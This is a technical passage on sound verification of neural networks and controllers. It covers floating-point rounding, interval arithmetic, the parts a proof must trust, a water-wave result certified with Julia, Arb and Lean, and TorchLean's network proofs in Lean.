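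*TAO* (2025) handles unpredictable hardware differently, by accepting a network's output if each operation's result lies within a tolerance based on rounding bounds and measured errors. A measured tolerance is useful for detecting wrong results but is not enough for a safety proof, which needs a bound that always holds.

### What outward rounding repairs

Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic, but many network verifiers don't apply it consistently. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between the theory behind current verifiers and their floating-point code.

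Arbitrary precision narrows the intervals but takes more time, and it does not remove the overestimate that arises when interval arithmetic treats related quantities as independent. Zhou and colleagues use both arbitrary precision and interval arithmetic to bound the slopes of ReLU networks. They regard a method as fully validated only if its theory and implementation are both sound. They find that fully validated methods don't scale but can check the results of faster ones.

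Neither technique proves anything about the deployed code. A verifier with unlimited precision would still return 2 for the sum above, even if the controller computed a different value.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that IEEE 754, the floating-point standard, largely leaves functions such as sine and tanh to software libraries, whose results differ between platforms. Rounding a library's answer up or down does not guarantee a valid bound if the answer is off by more than one rounding step. A proof about the pendulum therefore needs a sine function with a guaranteed error bound, such as the one in the interval library Arb.

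### What one has to trust

A typical computer-assisted proof about a controller relies on several parts that the proof itself does not check.

| Part | Possible mistake | Ways to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interval library | It rounds a bound the wrong way, so an interval misses the true value | Repeat the calculation with another library, or use one with a formal proof |
| Automatic differentiation | It returns one slope at a kink where several are needed | Enclose all the slopes, or use a test without derivatives |
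| Non-smoothness check | It tests only the middle of an interval and misses a kink near the end | Check both ends of the interval at every operation that can have a kink |
| Model of the plant | Friction, delays or sensor errors are missing | Measure the machine and allow for disturbances |
| Copy of the controller | Conversion to the verifier's file format changes the function | Run and verify the same representation |
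| Compiler and processor | They reorder operations or use a different precision | Fix these settings and include them in the proof |

Mistakes in the second and third rows can combine. A working non-smoothness check would have prevented the false proof about 2|x| + 0.001 in the section on kinks.

Copying equations between a paper and a program can also introduce errors. If the cart-and-pole program contained the misprint in Cyranka and colleagues' appendix, interval arithmetic would give correct bounds for the wrong plant.

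### A water wave from neural network to Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof. In principle, one then has to trust only a small core program, called the kernel, and the statement of the theorem. *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster, November 2026) shows how much a proof assistant can reduce what has to be trusted in a calculation that starts with a neural network. The paper studies waves that travel without changing shape under gravity and surface tension. This problem has no controller or kink, but a controller proof could use the same three stages.

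In the first stage, they trained networks to satisfy the wave equation, without any data from known waves. The error in an equation when one inserts an approximate solution is called the residual. After the first round of training, the largest residual at the sampled points was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Further networks corrected the remaining error, and Shavit and colleagues then converted the result into a sum of cosines and improved it with Newton's method:

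y(u) = a₀/2 + a₁ cos u + a₂ cos 2u + … + a₁₅₀ cos 150u.

The largest sampled residual was now 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴. They fixed the coefficients as exact fractions, so the proof does not depend on the network or its training.

The second stage bounds the residual between the sampled points as well. A program written in Julia with the Arb library calculates intervals for the residual and its derivatives at two million grid points. If U_m bounds the m-th derivative at a grid point and C₇ bounds the seventh derivative everywhere, Taylor's theorem limits the residual up to the next grid point, at distance h, to

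U₀ + U₁h + U₂h²/2! + … + U₆h⁶/6! + C₇h⁷/7!.

Here h is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so h⁷/7! is about 6 × 10⁻⁴³ and even an enormous C₇ adds little.

The formula for surface tension divides by a square root, so the program first proves that this denominator is always at least 0.344. The Taylor bound is valid only if the derivatives exist, so this step plays the same role as the check for kinks in a controller proof. The calculation took about 2 hours and 50 minutes and proved that the residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere. This bound is nine times the largest sampled value, and most of the difference comes from the width of the intervals.

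The third stage uses the proof assistant Lean. It assumes the Julia program's lower bound on the denominator and its bound on the residual over one period. Lean then proves that the residual bound holds for all u, because the wave repeats, and checks the final comparisons between fractions. A separate Lean library proves general facts that the method relies on, including the step from grid points to the whole interval.

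The formal check of this wave is therefore quite limited. Lean does not repeat the interval calculation, so if the Julia program returned too small a bound, Lean would accept it. Shavit and colleagues state this limit.

A language model helped write both the Julia program and the Lean proofs. Shavit and colleagues write that the result doesn't depend on the model's reliability. This is clearly true of the Lean deductions, because the kernel rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, though people still have to check that the definitions and theorem match what they intend. But an error by the model in the Julia program could invalidate the bound without Lean detecting it, so someone has to check that program by other means.

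The theorem also doesn't prove that an exact wave exists near the approximation, because a small residual is not enough. For example, x² + 10⁻¹³ = 0 has a residual of 10⁻¹³ at x = 0 but no real solution. For the contraction test, Shavit and colleagues have bounded G at the guess, but not the inverse of its derivative or how much the derivative changes nearby.

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, prove that solutions exist for simpler equations of the form u′ = f(t, u). They train one network to lie below the solution and another to lie above it. Interval arithmetic then checks that the lower function satisfies u′ ≤ f(t, u), that the upper one satisfies u′ ≥ f(t, u), and that the initial value lies between their starting values. If these checks succeed, a true solution lies between the two functions. Their theory allows both functions to have kinks. They don't use a proof assistant.

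### What TorchLean supplies

TorchLean lets users define, train and verify neural networks inside Lean. The same network definition can work with real numbers, intervals or a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The operations that TorchLean supports therefore need no conversion between file formats.

George and colleagues prove in Lean that interval bounds for these operations contain the true values. The proof covers ReLU at zero because the bounds need no derivative. They also prove that, for finite numbers, each basic operation in the 32-bit model gives the exact result rounded once. They assume that the processor used behaves like the model.

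George and colleagues treat ReLU differently in their theorem about automatic differentiation, which guarantees that the computed derivative is correct if every ReLU input is nonzero. At zero, the program uses a fixed value for ReLU's derivative, and they do not claim that the computed derivative then belongs to the generalised Jacobian. No fixed value could guarantee this for every network, as the examples with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) showed. For an orbit that avoids all kinks, however, Cyranka and colleagues' code already checks the theorem's condition.

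Bounds calculated inside Lean are still weaker than those from specialised tools. Of 30 questions about a digit classifier, Lean's interval bounds settled none and its straight-line bounds settled six, while bounds found by an external verifier would settle 13. TorchLean can check such bounds, so the program that found them doesn't have to be trusted. But these runs used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, and Lean's kernel can't check calculations with them, so the arithmetic still has to be trusted.

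### Has a proof assistant checked a controller?

In TorchLean's workflow for neural controllers with Lyapunov functions, an external program proposes the controller and the function, and Lean checks bounds on the function and its rate of change over a region. In a test of the search for counterexamples, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the 32-bit model in Lean. Lean also gave an upper bound of 0.187 on the loss over a small box. Positive values of this loss mark possible violations, so that bound alone does not prove the controller stable.

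*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) verifies safety properties of example networks in another proof assistant, Isabelle, but it covers only the networks, not closed loops. The vancomycin and aircraft proofs cover closed loops, but both use a separate program to check the network outside the proof assistant.

As of December 2026, no published proof about a trained neural controller appears to have been checked completely, including all the numerical bounds, in a proof assistant. A proof about a periodic orbit would be a good first candidate because the contraction test needs only finitely many inequalities. For the one-kink cycle between 1 and −1, the inequalities involve a few fractions. The pendulum's 28-step orbit would also need verified bounds on the sine function, and the cart and pole would need verified bounds on tanh and verified signs for up to 51,800 pre-activations.
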